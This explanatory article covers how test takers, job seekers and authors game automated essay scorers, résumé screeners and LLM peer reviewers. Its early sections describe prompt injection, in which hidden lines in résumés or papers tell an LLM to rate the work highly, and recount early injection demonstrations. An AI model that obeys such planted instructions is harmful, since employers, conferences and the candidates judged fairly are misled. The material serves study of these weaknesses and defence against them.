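# Gaming of automated essay scoring, résumé screening and AI peer review by the people being assessed

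## Automated assessors and the people they judge

An automated assessor is software that scores, ranks or reviews a person's work or application. Testing companies, employers and scientific conferences use such software largely because they receive more text than their human readers can handle. Many of the people being assessed know this, and some tailor their writing to the software.

Automated essay scoring predicts the score a human reader would give an essay. Testing companies use it on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which graduate schools consult in admissions, and on English tests that can determine admission to a foreign university. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) notes that software alone scored essays for the Pearson Test of English, while the GRE combined the automated score with a human one.

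Employers screen résumés with applicant tracking systems (ATS), software that stores, searches and often ranks job applications. Recruiters may never open a low-ranked application. Older systems match keywords. According to *Understanding Applicant Tracking Systems (ATS) Software Before Submitting a Resume* (2026), a guide from California State University, Long Beach, many companies now use AI versions that also weigh context.

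AI reviewers of research papers are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read and write as instructed. Conferences and individual reviewers use them to draft the reviews that help decide whether a paper is published, and research careers depend heavily on publication. Conferences are under pressure to automate. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about double the year before, and Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, points out that much reviewing falls to unpaid researchers early in their careers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AAAI added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. Reviewers also use LLMs without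 permission. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed reviewers at ICML, a machine learning conference with over 24,000 papers that year. Of the respondents forbidden to use an LLM, 22.5% said they had used one.

### What the software reads

In all these settings, the person with the most to gain from a high score writes the text being scored. In *ResumeShield*, a study of defences for résumé screening, Barach (2026) observes that this inverts the usual trust between an assessor and the material assessed. Human examiners have always faced the same problem, but they may become suspicious as they read, whereas a trick that works on one copy of a program will probably work on the other copies too.

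The other shared weakness is that the software cannot directly measure the quality that matters, so it measures something correlated with it. Page coined two terms for this in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, a 1967 paper from the first project to grade essays by computer. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as aptness of word choice. A "prox", now usually called a proxy, is a feature that a computer can count and that tends to go with the trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

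Early résumé software rested on the same idea. *Method and apparatus for automatic categorization of applicants from resumes*, a patent by Sobotka, Leung and colleagues for the company Resumix, describes a program that sorts applicants into job categories by adding up weights for "buzzwords". "MacWrite", a word processor, counted towards a clerical job. The inventors noted that a skilled recruiter can tell which of an applicant's listed skills are real and which are "fluff", a judgement that adding up word weights leaves out.

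An LLM's proxies are harder to name because nobody writes a list of features for it, but it still has only the text. An LLM that reviews a paper reads the paper's account of an experiment without seeing the experiment itself, so a confident account may substitute for a good result. Human reviewers are often in much the same position.

The software can also read something different from what a person sees. A document file such as a PDF stores both the look of the page and a text layer, the machine-readable words that someone gets when copying a paragraph. Hidden text is words in the text layer that a human reader can't see, such as white letters on a white page. In *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font*, Schneier (2023) describes job seekers pasting keywords or the whole job advert into their résumés in white.

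With LLMs, hidden text can also be used for prompt injection, which means placing text in material that an LLM will read to steer what the LLM does. This works because an LLM receives both its instructions and its material as text, and many applications simply join the two together. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. Instruction injection gives the model an instruction, such as a line in tiny type telling it to rate the candidate highly. Data injection adds content without an instruction, such as a list of skills in the same colour as the background.

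Hiding text and injecting prompts are separate acts, although they often go together. An instruction to the model can be visible at the foot of a page, as some are in Barach's test set. White keywords aimed at an old keyword matcher are hidden text but not prompt injection, because no LLM reads them. If an LLM does read them, the same keywords are data injection. Barach's definition of injection centres on candidate text that ends up where the model takes its instructions from, which fits instructions better than lists of skills. Any count of "injections" therefore depends considerably on the definition used.

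### Gaming, improving, lying and outsourcing

People who know how an automated assessor scores them can change something about themselves or their application in response. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement by the causal effects of such changes. A change is gaming if it raises the software's estimate of the quality that matters but leaves the quality itself unchanged, and improvement if it raises both.

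Their example is a software company that filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If writing open-source code makes people better engineers, applicants who do more of it purely to please the filter still improve. If instead skill leads engineers to contribute more, but contributing doesn't build skill, extra contributions raise the company's estimate of an applicant's skill without changing the skill itself. Applicants behave identically in both cases, so watching them more closely won't show whether they are improving or only gaming the filter.

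For a whole population, Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule f brings about as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

that is, average quality once everyone has adapted, minus average quality before. They class a rule as encouraging improvement if I(f) is above zero, and otherwise as encouraging gaming. A crude proxy does not automatically fail this test. They construct a case in which the rule looks only at a feature with no causal effect on quality, and people improve all the same, because raising the feature and the real thing together costs less than raising the feature alone. A scorer that counts uncommon words might work like this if pupils found it easier to pick the words up from books than from lists. A pupil who learns to write better is not gaming, then, even if the score was the only motive.

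Lying is harder to separate from gaming, because an invented degree also raises a score without raising the quality behind it. The useful difference is that an invented degree, which is visible on the page, fools a human reader as well as software, and the employer finds out by calling the university. Gaming exploits a gap between what the software measures and what a careful reader of the same page would conclude. Barach accordingly sets visible false claims aside as "a truthfulness problem". Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) likewise treats fake employers and certificates as lying, but puts white-text keywords and hidden prompts in a grey area, where some candidates argue that the words relate to the job and employers call the practice deceptive. A hidden list of skills the applicant lacks is both gaming and lying.

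When students outsource an essay to a friend or an LLM, the score can describe the wrong person even if the essay fully deserves it. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes instructors who try to catch this by planting invisible instructions in assignments, so that an LLM-written essay will contain some absurd word. Assessors outsource their work too, and Lin points out that a hidden instruction in a paper has no effect unless a reviewer or an editorial system passes the paper to an LLM.

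These terms don't establish who is in the right. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "gaming" usually carries a moral judgement from the point of view of whoever runs the system, and the system may deserve some of the blame. A commenter under Schneier's post defended white text as useful against job adverts that demand five years' experience in a two-year-old technology.

### Hard cases

An applicant who has run a firm's payroll for ten years might change "paid the staff" to "payroll administration" on their résumé to match a job advert. Careers offices recommend such changes; Oklahoma State University's *ATS-Applicant Tracking System*, a guide for job seekers, advises including all possible keywords for the job. This seems closer to correction than gaming, although it meets the definition of gaming because the score rises and the applicant is no better at payroll. The software had scored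 the applicant too low because it missed a synonym, and the new wording makes the score more accurate, in words that a recruiter can see and ask about. It is no longer correction if the applicant adds a keyword for a skill they lack, or pastes in the whole advert in white text. Even the honest change puts equally good payroll clerks who never heard the advice at a disadvantage.

Padding is easier to judge. Suspecting that the scorer rewards length, the writer of a sound essay adds two paragraphs that restate the first. The essay already deserved a good score, but the extra paragraphs add nothing that deserves a higher one, so the padding is gaming. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani list similar tactics, including repeated paragraphs, fancier synonyms, words borrowed from the question, and unnecessary "shell language", the stock phrases that organise an argument. Shell language is harder to judge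 because teachers recommend signposts and readers use them. A rough test is whether a reader would miss the addition if it were deleted.

Whether it is acceptable to have an LLM polish a truthful cover letter depends on what the employer wants the letter to show. If it is meant to convey the applicant's real experience, the polish is hardly worse than a friend's proofreading. But if the job consists of writing, the applicant has outsourced the skill being tested. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) propose a principle for research papers that carries over fairly well. They say that reviewers may acknowledge clearer writing, but that better presentation of unchanged content should not inflate a paper's perceived scientific value. Similarly, a polished letter can fairly score higher for clarity, but if it also scores higher for experience, the assessor has made a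 mistake. An applicant who keeps rewording the letter to exploit that mistake is gaming the assessment.

### What kind of evidence

Much of the early argument about essay scoring drew on demonstrations by critics. The best known critic is Les Perelman, a retired professor of writing at MIT, whose case against automated scoring Ravitch (2018) retells with approval. Perelman and a group of students also built BABEL, a program that generates nonsense essays. One good demonstration can prove that a failure is possible but not show how often it happens, and the critic has usually picked the example that makes the software look worst.

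In laboratory experiments, researchers know what they planted, so they can measure how the software responds to it. In *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System*, a study for the council that owns the GMAT business-school test, Rudner, Garcia and Welch (2005) planted 13 fake essays among 500 real ones for each of six questions. Ten of the 13 answered a different question, one only repeated the question, one repeated the same text over and over, and one was half genuine answer and half question. Whether the results of an experiment carry over to real use depends on how closely the set-up resembles it. Barach compares each résumé with and without the injected text, which isolates the text's effect, but the résumés are synthetic and a simulated model does the screening.

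Studies of real applicants, students and authors show what people do when something is at stake. Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company, and Lin searched public archives of preprints, papers that authors post before formal publication. Such studies are weaker evidence of whether the trick worked, because a hidden line proves an attempt but the researcher seldom knows what score the file would have received without it. Searches also miss some attempts. Lin notes that authors could insert an instruction while a paper is under review and remove it before they publish.

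### From punched cards to hidden instructions

Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964, with clerks typing school essays onto punched cards. In a 1966 article, which Beigman Klebanov and Madnani quote, he anticipated an objection about gaming: "Won't this grading system be easy to con?" The question hardly mattered for a long time. Students wrote by hand and the personal computer did not exist, so Page put the project aside. Education Week (1995) reported this when computers had become common in schools and the large tests were adding essays.

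Sobotka and colleagues filed their patent for résumé software in May 1989, and applicant tracking systems spread with web-based job applications in the mid-1990s. In 1999 the GMAT became the first large-scale test to use automated essay scoring. It replaced one of the two human readers with e-rater, the scoring engine of Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE.

It is unclear when applicants began putting white text in résumés, but Fortune (2024) called it a years-old trick that was becoming popular again. Prompt injection can be dated to September 2022. On 11 September, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early LLM, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do so. Willison (2022) named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and compared it to SQL injection, an older attack in which words typed into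 a form run as commands to a database. In March 2023, by Lin's account, the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information, and job applicants soon put hidden instructions in résumés. In July 2025, the magazine *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions in their papers for any LLM a reviewer might use.

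## How essay-scoring software computes a score, and why nonsense scored well

*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes the second version of ETS's engine in unusual detail. Later versions have more features but compute a score in much the same way.

### From essay to score

Before the software can score essays, trained readers give each essay in a sample a single score for overall quality. Attali and Burstein had more than 25,000 essays, on 64 questions, from school pupils, business-school applicants and learners of English. Two readers had scored each one from 1 to 6.

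E-rater V.2 predicts the readers' scores from ten features. Four are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) and style. To find faulty grammar, the program looks for pairs of neighbouring words that are unexpectedly rare in a large body of edited text. For each rate, it adds one to the number of errors, so that no essay has a rate of zero, and then divides by the number of words. As a result, the longer of two faultless essays has the lower error rate.

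Two more features measure structure. A separate program, trained on essays that people had marked up, labels each part of the essay as introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. The organisation feature compares these labels with a standard five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three main points with a supporting idea each, and a conclusion. An essay loses credit for a missing part but gains none for a fourth main point. The development feature is the average length of the labelled parts. The program will probably label a sentence as a supporting idea if it looks like one, even if it doesn't support any point in the essay.

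Another two features describe the vocabulary: how rare the words are in general English, and how many letters they have on average.

The last two depend on the question. For each of the six score levels, the program gives every word a weight

W = (F / F_max) × log(N / n),

where F is the number of times the word occurs in essays at that level, F_max is the same count for the commonest word at that level, N is the number of essays in the sample and n is the number that contain the word. A word gets a high weight if it is common at that level but absent from most essays. The program weights the words of the new essay in a similar way and measures how closely they match each of the six levels. One feature is the level that matches best, and the other is the closeness of the match with the top level. Word order plays no part in either, so an essay would keep both values if someone shuffled its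 words.

To combine the ten features, the program first puts them on a common scale. It subtracts the average from each one and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely essays vary. Then

score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀),

where the z's are the rescaled features and the w's are their weights. The weights can come from regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best predict the readers' scores, or from experts' judgement. The constants a and b give the scores the same average and spread as a human reader's.

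When Attali and Burstein fitted the weights by regression, organisation and development generally had the largest weights. The two features that depend on the question together had about 15% of the total weight, and a version of the scorer without them agreed with human readers about as well as the full version did.

Despite their names, the features for organisation and development together largely measure essay length, at least if their weights are similar. Length is not itself on the list of features, and Attali and Burstein write that they took great care to keep the features relatively independent of it. But in the later definitions given by Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, organisation is the logarithm of the number of labelled parts and development is the logarithm of their average length. The sum of the two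 is therefore the logarithm of the number of parts times their average length, which is the length of the essay. Their data fit this. Essays by GPT-4o, one of the LLMs they tested, average 2.457 for organisation and 3.794 for development. The sum, 6.251, is the natural logarithm of about 518, and those essays were slightly over 500 words long.

### Agreement with human readers

The usual check compares the software's scores with those of a second human reader. Attali and Burstein fitted their models to the first reader's scores. In nine of ten sets of essays, the models' predictions agreed with the second reader's scores as often as the first reader's scores did. The exception was a GMAT task in which test takers critiqued an argument.

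Others have found much the same. In 2012 Mark Shermis of the University of Akron ran more than 16,000 school essays from six US states through nine companies' engines. eSchool News' *Facing a robo-grader?* (2012) quotes the university's verdict of "virtually identical levels of accuracy". For the current TOEFL, an English test that ETS runs for people applying to universities, Manna (2025), in *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual*, reports a correlation of 0.86 between the engine's writing scores and the average of two human readers, and 0.85 between the readers themselves. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together.)

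The software is also consistent. Attali and Burstein compared the scores of almost 2,000 pupils who had each written two essays on different questions. The correlation between a pupil's two scores was 0.59 for e-rater and 0.58 for the average of two human readers.

These results may be enough for sincere essays, but agreement is easier to reach than it sounds. Attali and Burstein, who built the engine, observe that a scorer that considers only an essay's length agrees with human readers almost as well as those readers agree with one another. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they add. Perelman, the engine's best-known critic, cites them in his case against automated scoring, *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*.

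Length predicts scores so well because, in a timed exam, people who write fluently and have something to say tend to write more. Human readers may also be partly at fault. Perelman claimed he could guess the scores of SAT essays from across a room by their length, and demonstrated this to a New York Times reporter in 2005, according to Slashdot's *Grading Software Fooled By Nonsense Essay Generator*. People scored the SAT essay at that time, and software that learns from such scores will learn to reward length too. In the National Council of Teachers of English's *Robo-Grading of Student Writing Is Fueled by New Study* (2012), Bob Broad, a professor of English at Illinois State University, complained that graders in the Shermis study had learned to skim for a few key items, so the software was matching "human readers trained to read like machines".

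Even perfect agreement with excellent readers would not show what a scoring engine measures. If the better-argued essays in a sample are also the longer ones, a scorer that follows the argument and one that counts words will give the same scores, and a million more essays of the same kind would not tell them apart. Only essays whose length doesn't match the quality of their argument can do that. Sincere writers seldom produce such essays, but someone trying to raise the score has every reason to. A correlation of 0.86 on sincere essays therefore doesn't show how the engine scores insincere ones.

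Scoring software can overrate essays written by LLMs even when nobody is trying to trick it. Zhong and colleagues had ten LLMs write 2,000 essays on two GRE questions, then had e-rater and GRE readers score them. The readers did not know that any of the essays were machine-written. E-rater's average was higher than the readers' for every model. The gap was 0.3 points for Google's Gemini, whose essays the readers rated highest, and over two points for an early version of Meta's Llama, which averaged 4.04 from e-rater and 1.82 from the readers.

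Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, explains that e-rater learned its weights from essays by people, who usually reason soundly when their grammar is correct and their organisation is clear. An LLM can produce correct grammar without sound reasoning. Hao, a director of research at ETS who worked on the study, maintains that e-rater isn't flawed and that AI has changed the assumptions behind it. This is a fair account of the history, but it also means that years of good agreement with human readers did not predict a two-point error.

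### A toy scorer

An invented scorer with three features makes the arithmetic easier to follow:

score = 0.5 + 0.006 × words + 0.5 × (mean word length − 4) + 0.4 × paragraphs.

Suppose that one person writes a clear, short essay and another writes impressive nonsense.

| | Clear essay | Nonsense essay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Words (250 and 500) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Mean word length (4.4 and 5.6 letters) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
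| Paragraphs (3 and 4) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Score out of 6 | 3.4 | 5.9 |

The nonsense essay scores 2.5 points higher, and 1.5 of those points come from its length. Regression on a sample of sincere essays might well produce similar weights, and the resulting scores might match readers' scores quite often. A fourth feature that deducts points for bad grammar would not help, because nonsense can be grammatical. The writer of the clear essay could also raise its score by pasting it in twice. With 500 words and six paragraphs, it would score 6.1, above the top of the scale.

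E-rater is much more sophisticated than this. For instance, it gives no credit for a fourth main point, and it compares an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same question. But it too adds up separate features, and in V.2 none of them measures whether one sentence follows from another.

### ETS invites writers to trick e-rater

ETS tested e-rater for this weakness before using it on the GRE. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited people to write essays that e-rater would score wrongly. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarizes the study in detail.

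Twenty-seven people took part, including students, linguistics professors and writing specialists from ETS. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. For each of two GRE questions, they were asked to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, and to explain why they expected those scores. Two trained readers also scored the essays. They knew the study's general purpose but not what each writer had intended.

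Writers found it easier to get too high a score from e-rater than too low a score. Of the 30 essays written to score too high, 26 received a higher score from e-rater than from the human readers. The difference was only half a point for six of these, which could be ordinary disagreement. It was at least one point for the other 20, including three essays with a difference of three points or more on a six-point scale. Only 10 of the 24 essays written to score too low did so.

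The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. It worked almost as well to repeat one paragraph while rewording its first sentence, substituting a few words and reordering the remaining sentences. Other writers rambled or argued badly, but used complex sentences and many words related to the topic.

The same researchers had also collected GRE essays from about 1,700 prospective graduate students who were trying to write well. On those essays, e-rater came within a point of the human readers 93% of the time, and the readers came within a point of each other 99% of the time. Judged on those essays alone, the software would have seemed nearly interchangeable with a person. On the trick essays, the readers were still within a point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater was within a point of them only 65% of the time. The correlation between the two readers' scores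 on the trick essays was 0.82, while the correlations between e-rater's scores and each reader's were only 0.42 and 0.37.

The study used only 63 essays, and the people who wrote them knew far more about e-rater than a typical candidate would, so it doesn't show how often such tricks would work in an exam. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might fail to evaluate essays accurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test. ETS later added filters that send repetitive and off-topic essays to human readers. It began using e-rater on the GRE in 2008.

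### Perelman's essays and the BABEL generator

Perelman tested e-rater while ETS still gave him access to it. In 2012 the New York Times, as quoted by MIT News, reported his findings, including that the engine "can be easily gamed". One of his essays blamed high college fees on greedy teaching assistants, who supposedly earned six times as much as college presidents and received private jets and film roles. E-rater gave it the top score of 6, according to The Verge Today's *Erater robotic essay grader effectiveness*.

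That essay made sense as English. It was just false, and e-rater did not check facts. Human readers who are scoring the quality of the writing may let false claims pass as well. A post by the English teacher Peter Greene, NEPC's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays*, recalls that in 2007 Perelman gamed the SAT essay with a passage about a president called "Franklin Delenor Roosevelt" and "the communist threat of success". (NEPC is an education policy centre at the University of Colorado.)

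A better objection from defenders of the software was that an expert writer might fool it but a student could not. Perelman explains in *BABEL Generator* that he set out to test this with a computer program, which would be less intelligent than any student. With Louis Sobel, Milo Beckman and Damien Jiang, he built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, in 2014. A user types in up to three keywords, and the program writes an essay in less than a second.

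BABEL builds on the Dada Engine, which generates random text from a grammar, a set of rules for which sorts of word may go where. The program fills those places more or less at random. The resulting text is meaningless, but its sentences are mostly well formed, and it contains common linking phrases and long, rare words that have some connection with the keywords. From the keyword "privacy", BABEL produced an essay that included the words "Humankind will always subjugate privateness". The essay scored 5.4 out of 6 on MY Access!, a commercial product for practising writing.

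The team tried BABEL's essays on several engines, including e-rater and Vantage's IntelliMetric. Perelman writes that the first attempt succeeded and that all the engines consistently gave the essays high scores.

Perelman publishes the individual e-rater results. The team submitted the essays to ETS's ScoreItNow! online practice service for the GRE General Test, where e-rater scores essays without a human reader. Of the 38 that received a score, 16 got a 6, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4, an average of 5.3. The four shortest essays, at 481 to 536 words, got the 4s, and no essay under 896 words got a 6. This is consistent with length raising the score, although longer essays also contain more of anything else that might raise it. A 1,071-word essay received no proper score because it was over the length limit. The automatic comments credited the high-scoring essays with "a clear and insightful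 position".

BABEL less clearly answers the objection about experts. The program has no intelligence of its own, but its makers used their knowledge of what the engines rewarded to write it, so it contained their expertise. Perelman also claims that students could learn to do something similar by sprinkling their prose with long, pretentious words. BABEL makes this plausible, but an essay of pure nonsense can't show how much a few such words would help an ordinary essay. In a 2014 experiment by Isaac Bejar and colleagues, software replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80 to 90% of the essays.

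### ETS's detector

ETS's own researchers confirmed on a much larger scale that BABEL worked. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions from three tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5, and its existing warnings for suspicious essays flagged none of them. A 2016 version with new features for grammaticality and coherence lowered many scores to 3, but Cahill and colleagues concede that a 3 was still much higher than the essays deserved.

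To find out why, Cahill and colleagues compared each feature of the BABEL essays with the same feature in sincere essays that had received similar scores from e-rater. They used a statistic that is 0 if two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. For vocabulary rarity it was 1.00 in all five of the writing tasks they studied, so BABEL's words were rarer than those of practically any real candidate. The regression associated rarer words with better essays, and it kept giving credit for them far beyond the range where anyone had checked this. As Cahill and colleagues put it, e-rater responds to the value of a feature and takes no account of how unusual that value is.

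The detector uses the same features as e-rater, so the extreme values that raise a BABEL essay's score also help the detector identify it. The detector is a random forest, a program that classifies essays by a vote among many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to an essay's features. Cahill and colleagues trained it on 165,070 essays, about half of them from BABEL, and tested it on another 41,260, all of which it classified correctly.

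The detector's perfect accuracy is less impressive because the two groups barely overlap and all the nonsense comes from one generator. The rate of false alarms matters more. When the researchers ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged only 90 by their task-by-task count (the 76 in their abstract is for one task). Human readers had given 89 of those 90 a score of 1 or less, or had judged them impossible to score.

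They also tried a more general approach, which measures how closely an essay's words relate to one another by averaging the similarity of every pair of words. BABEL's essays scored lower on this measure than sincere essays did. It separated the two groups well in four of the tasks, but the groups overlapped considerably in the fifth, where candidates summarise two sources.

The patent, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor's *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2023), issued on 26 December 2023.

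Perelman answered that no student can use BABEL in an exam, so the detector solves a problem that does not exist. Greene accused ETS of trying to catch its critics when it should have been improving its scorer. Perelman had already complained that ETS would no longer give him access to e-rater unless it could review his publications and remove references to the company.

Perelman also repeated the experiment with longer essays, each made by shuffling together the sentences of two BABEL essays on the same keywords. This should remove any accidental connection between consecutive sentences. According to NEPC, e-rater still gave high scores. Cahill and colleagues had written that an improved version would soon stop giving such essays real scores. It isn't clear from Greene's account whether the version Perelman used lacked the detector or his longer essays got past it.

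Perelman seems to be right on the main point. He used BABEL to find out what e-rater rewards, and a program that recognises BABEL's output does not change those rewards. Cahill and colleagues come close to agreeing, since they accept that a student is unlikely to produce such text in an exam and that an essay with a little nonsense among reasonable sentences would be harder to catch. Greene's accusation is less fair, because the coherence features and the work on related words were attempts to improve the scorer itself.

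ETS also replies that in some important exams a person reads the essay as well. Cahill and colleagues point out that on the GRE and the TOEFL at the time, an essay went to expert readers if e-rater and the human reader scored it very differently, and e-rater's score then usually didn't count. No BABEL essay would have kept a high score under that process. The strength of this reply depends on whether a person still reads the essays.

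### Who reads the essay in 2026

Wendler and Bridgeman describe the GRE's "check score" arrangement, in which ETS uses e-rater's score only to check a human reader's. If the two scores agree, the human score stands. If they don't, a second person reads the essay, and the result comes from the human scores alone. ETS chose this arrangement partly because e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did, and averaging the human and e-rater scores would have included that difference in the results.

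The toy scorer shows how much it matters whether the machine's score is averaged with a human reader's or only used to check it. Suppose a human reader gives the nonsense essay a 1 and the machine gives it a 5.9. Averaging the two produces 3.45. If the machine's score is only a check, the disagreement brings in a second reader, and the essay presumably gets a 1. Gaming e-rater could still help a little, because if the first reader was too generous, an equally inflated machine score would prevent a second reading.

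Accounts of e-rater's current role in GRE scoring are not entirely consistent. Greene writes that e-rater provides half of the final GRE score, and Beigman Klebanov and Madnani also describe a combination of human and automated scores. When e-rater is used as a check score, however, it contributes nothing to the final score. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* states that e-rater scores the essays and content experts review all of them, but it doesn't explain how the scores combine. College Ave's *How is the GRE Scored?* (July 2026), a student lender's guide, also lists both human review and e-rater.

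The TOEFL now relies less on human scorers. According to TOEFL Resources, a teacher's blog, a person and a machine traditionally both scored every response. For the version of the test that began in January 2026, ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2026) states that the company's AI engine scores the writing, and that human ratings are used to train and oversee it. Manna adds that people score the responses to which the engine gives low-confidence scores, and regularly review a random sample of the others. The engine may therefore score many candidates' emails and discussion posts, the two longer writing tasks, without anyone reading them.

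The new engine's features clearly derive from e-rater's. Manna's examples include the number of sentences, word frequency, grammatical errors, similarity to the question, hedging words (as a sign of politeness) and discourse coherence, which V.2 lacked. The reported correlation of 0.86 comes from a random sample of responses, so it is open to the same doubt as the earlier figures.

ETS's practice site scores essays with software alone, as the Pearson Test of English did in 2020, but a wrong score does less harm on a practice site. Australia planned to have software score the writing in its national school tests by 2020. Perelman wrote a critical report for the teachers' union in 2017, and the authorities later postponed the plan indefinitely.

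When no human reads an essay, the engine's own warnings have to catch nonsense, as a human reader does on the GRE. The older warnings in e-rater missed every one of more than 100,000 nonsense essays, so the detector is more useful on a test like the new TOEFL than Perelman's answer allows. However, it recognises only one kind of nonsense, which candidates are unlikely to write.

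## What test takers do to raise a machine's score

Candidates can't use BABEL in an exam, but they can memorise decent English passages that fit almost any question. Pupils working at home can experiment with an automated grader until they find out what raises their scores.

### Keyword lists on Edgenuity

In September 2020 the technology site The Verge reported that American pupils had worked out how to get full marks on short-answer questions on Edgenuity, a platform for online classes. According to The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*, one boy got 50% on an assignment, and the grade arrived within seconds. His mother looked at the correct answers, which Edgenuity showed at the end, and guessed that the software was searching for keywords. From then on, according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*, he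 answered each question with two long sentences followed by a list of anything that seemed relevant. For a question about the advantages of Constantinople's location, his list included "wealth", "caravan", "ship" and "India".

Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* adds that some pupils got a perfect score by copying the question into the answer box. This takes even less knowledge than listing keywords, which requires a pupil to know, for example, that Constantinople had something to do with trade. Another student, quoted in ArtsJournal's *Students Figured Out AI Was Grading Their Work*, tried to keep the answers fairly coherent because bare keywords seemed "a bit cheap".

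These pupils saw their grades, so the trick almost certainly worked for them. It is much less clear how many others used it. More than 20,000 US schools had the platform, but the press accounts name only a few pupils. Short answers were a small part of the work, so full marks on them may not have changed many final grades.

### Measuring how easily a scorer is fooled

The family's method was to change an answer and see what happened to the grade. A testing company can do the same thing systematically before it relies on a scorer. An ETS patent, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues' *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (2019), sets out the procedure: score a set of responses, make the same change to each one, score them again and compare. In its simplest form, the result is

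G = average of [S(x′) − S(x)],

where S(x) is the engine's score for an original response and S(x′) is its score for the changed version. If the change adds nothing that deserves credit, any average rise is undeserved. This is convenient because nobody has to decide what score each response should have received.

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, applied this approach to three open-source engines that had done well in a public competition for scoring short answers. They tested whether lengthening an answer, reusing words from the question or adding general academic vocabulary raised its score. According to Cahill and colleagues, some of these simple changes had significant effects, but the engines differed greatly. Higgins and Heilman also noted that people cannot tell how susceptible an engine is from its design and settings alone. A company therefore has to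 test its own engine, probably again after every update.

Such simulations show what would happen if everyone used a trick, but not whether anyone does. They may also understate the danger, because a program inserts words mechanically, while a practised candidate can choose where to put them.

### Shell language

Research on shell language, the stock phrases that organise an argument, gives a better idea of what candidates do in real exams. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, built a program to detect shell language and ran it on over 200,000 GRE essays. They checked its output against the judgements of two scoring experts, then used it to choose essays for rescoring. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores, although those scores were lenient compared with the lower ones the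 essays received the second time.

This is good evidence about the GRE's scoring process as a whole, in which human readers determine the result, but weaker evidence about e-rater. In a later ETS study, Ramineni and Williamson's *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (2018), GRE readers said they were trained to treat shell text neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it. E-rater had no such training. According to the study, as quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, e-rater "may be overscoring essays with the heavy presence of shell text".

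Ramineni and Williamson also found that human readers seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. A reader might, for instance, cap an essay without ideas at 3, however fluent it is. In e-rater's weighted sum, fluency can make up for missing ideas.

Memorised text may also help to explain why e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China so much higher than human readers did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools there taught students to memorise long passages, which human readers recognised as slightly off the topic and e-rater did not. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, quotes this explanation and adds that e-rater misses at least half of all errors with "a" and "the", which may inflate the scores of Mandarin speakers. However, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, found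 no such gap for Taiwan, where candidates also speak Mandarin. This counts against Perelman's explanation and somewhat in favour of coaching, but the evidence is indirect, because comparing the averages of two places can't show which candidates had memorised anything.

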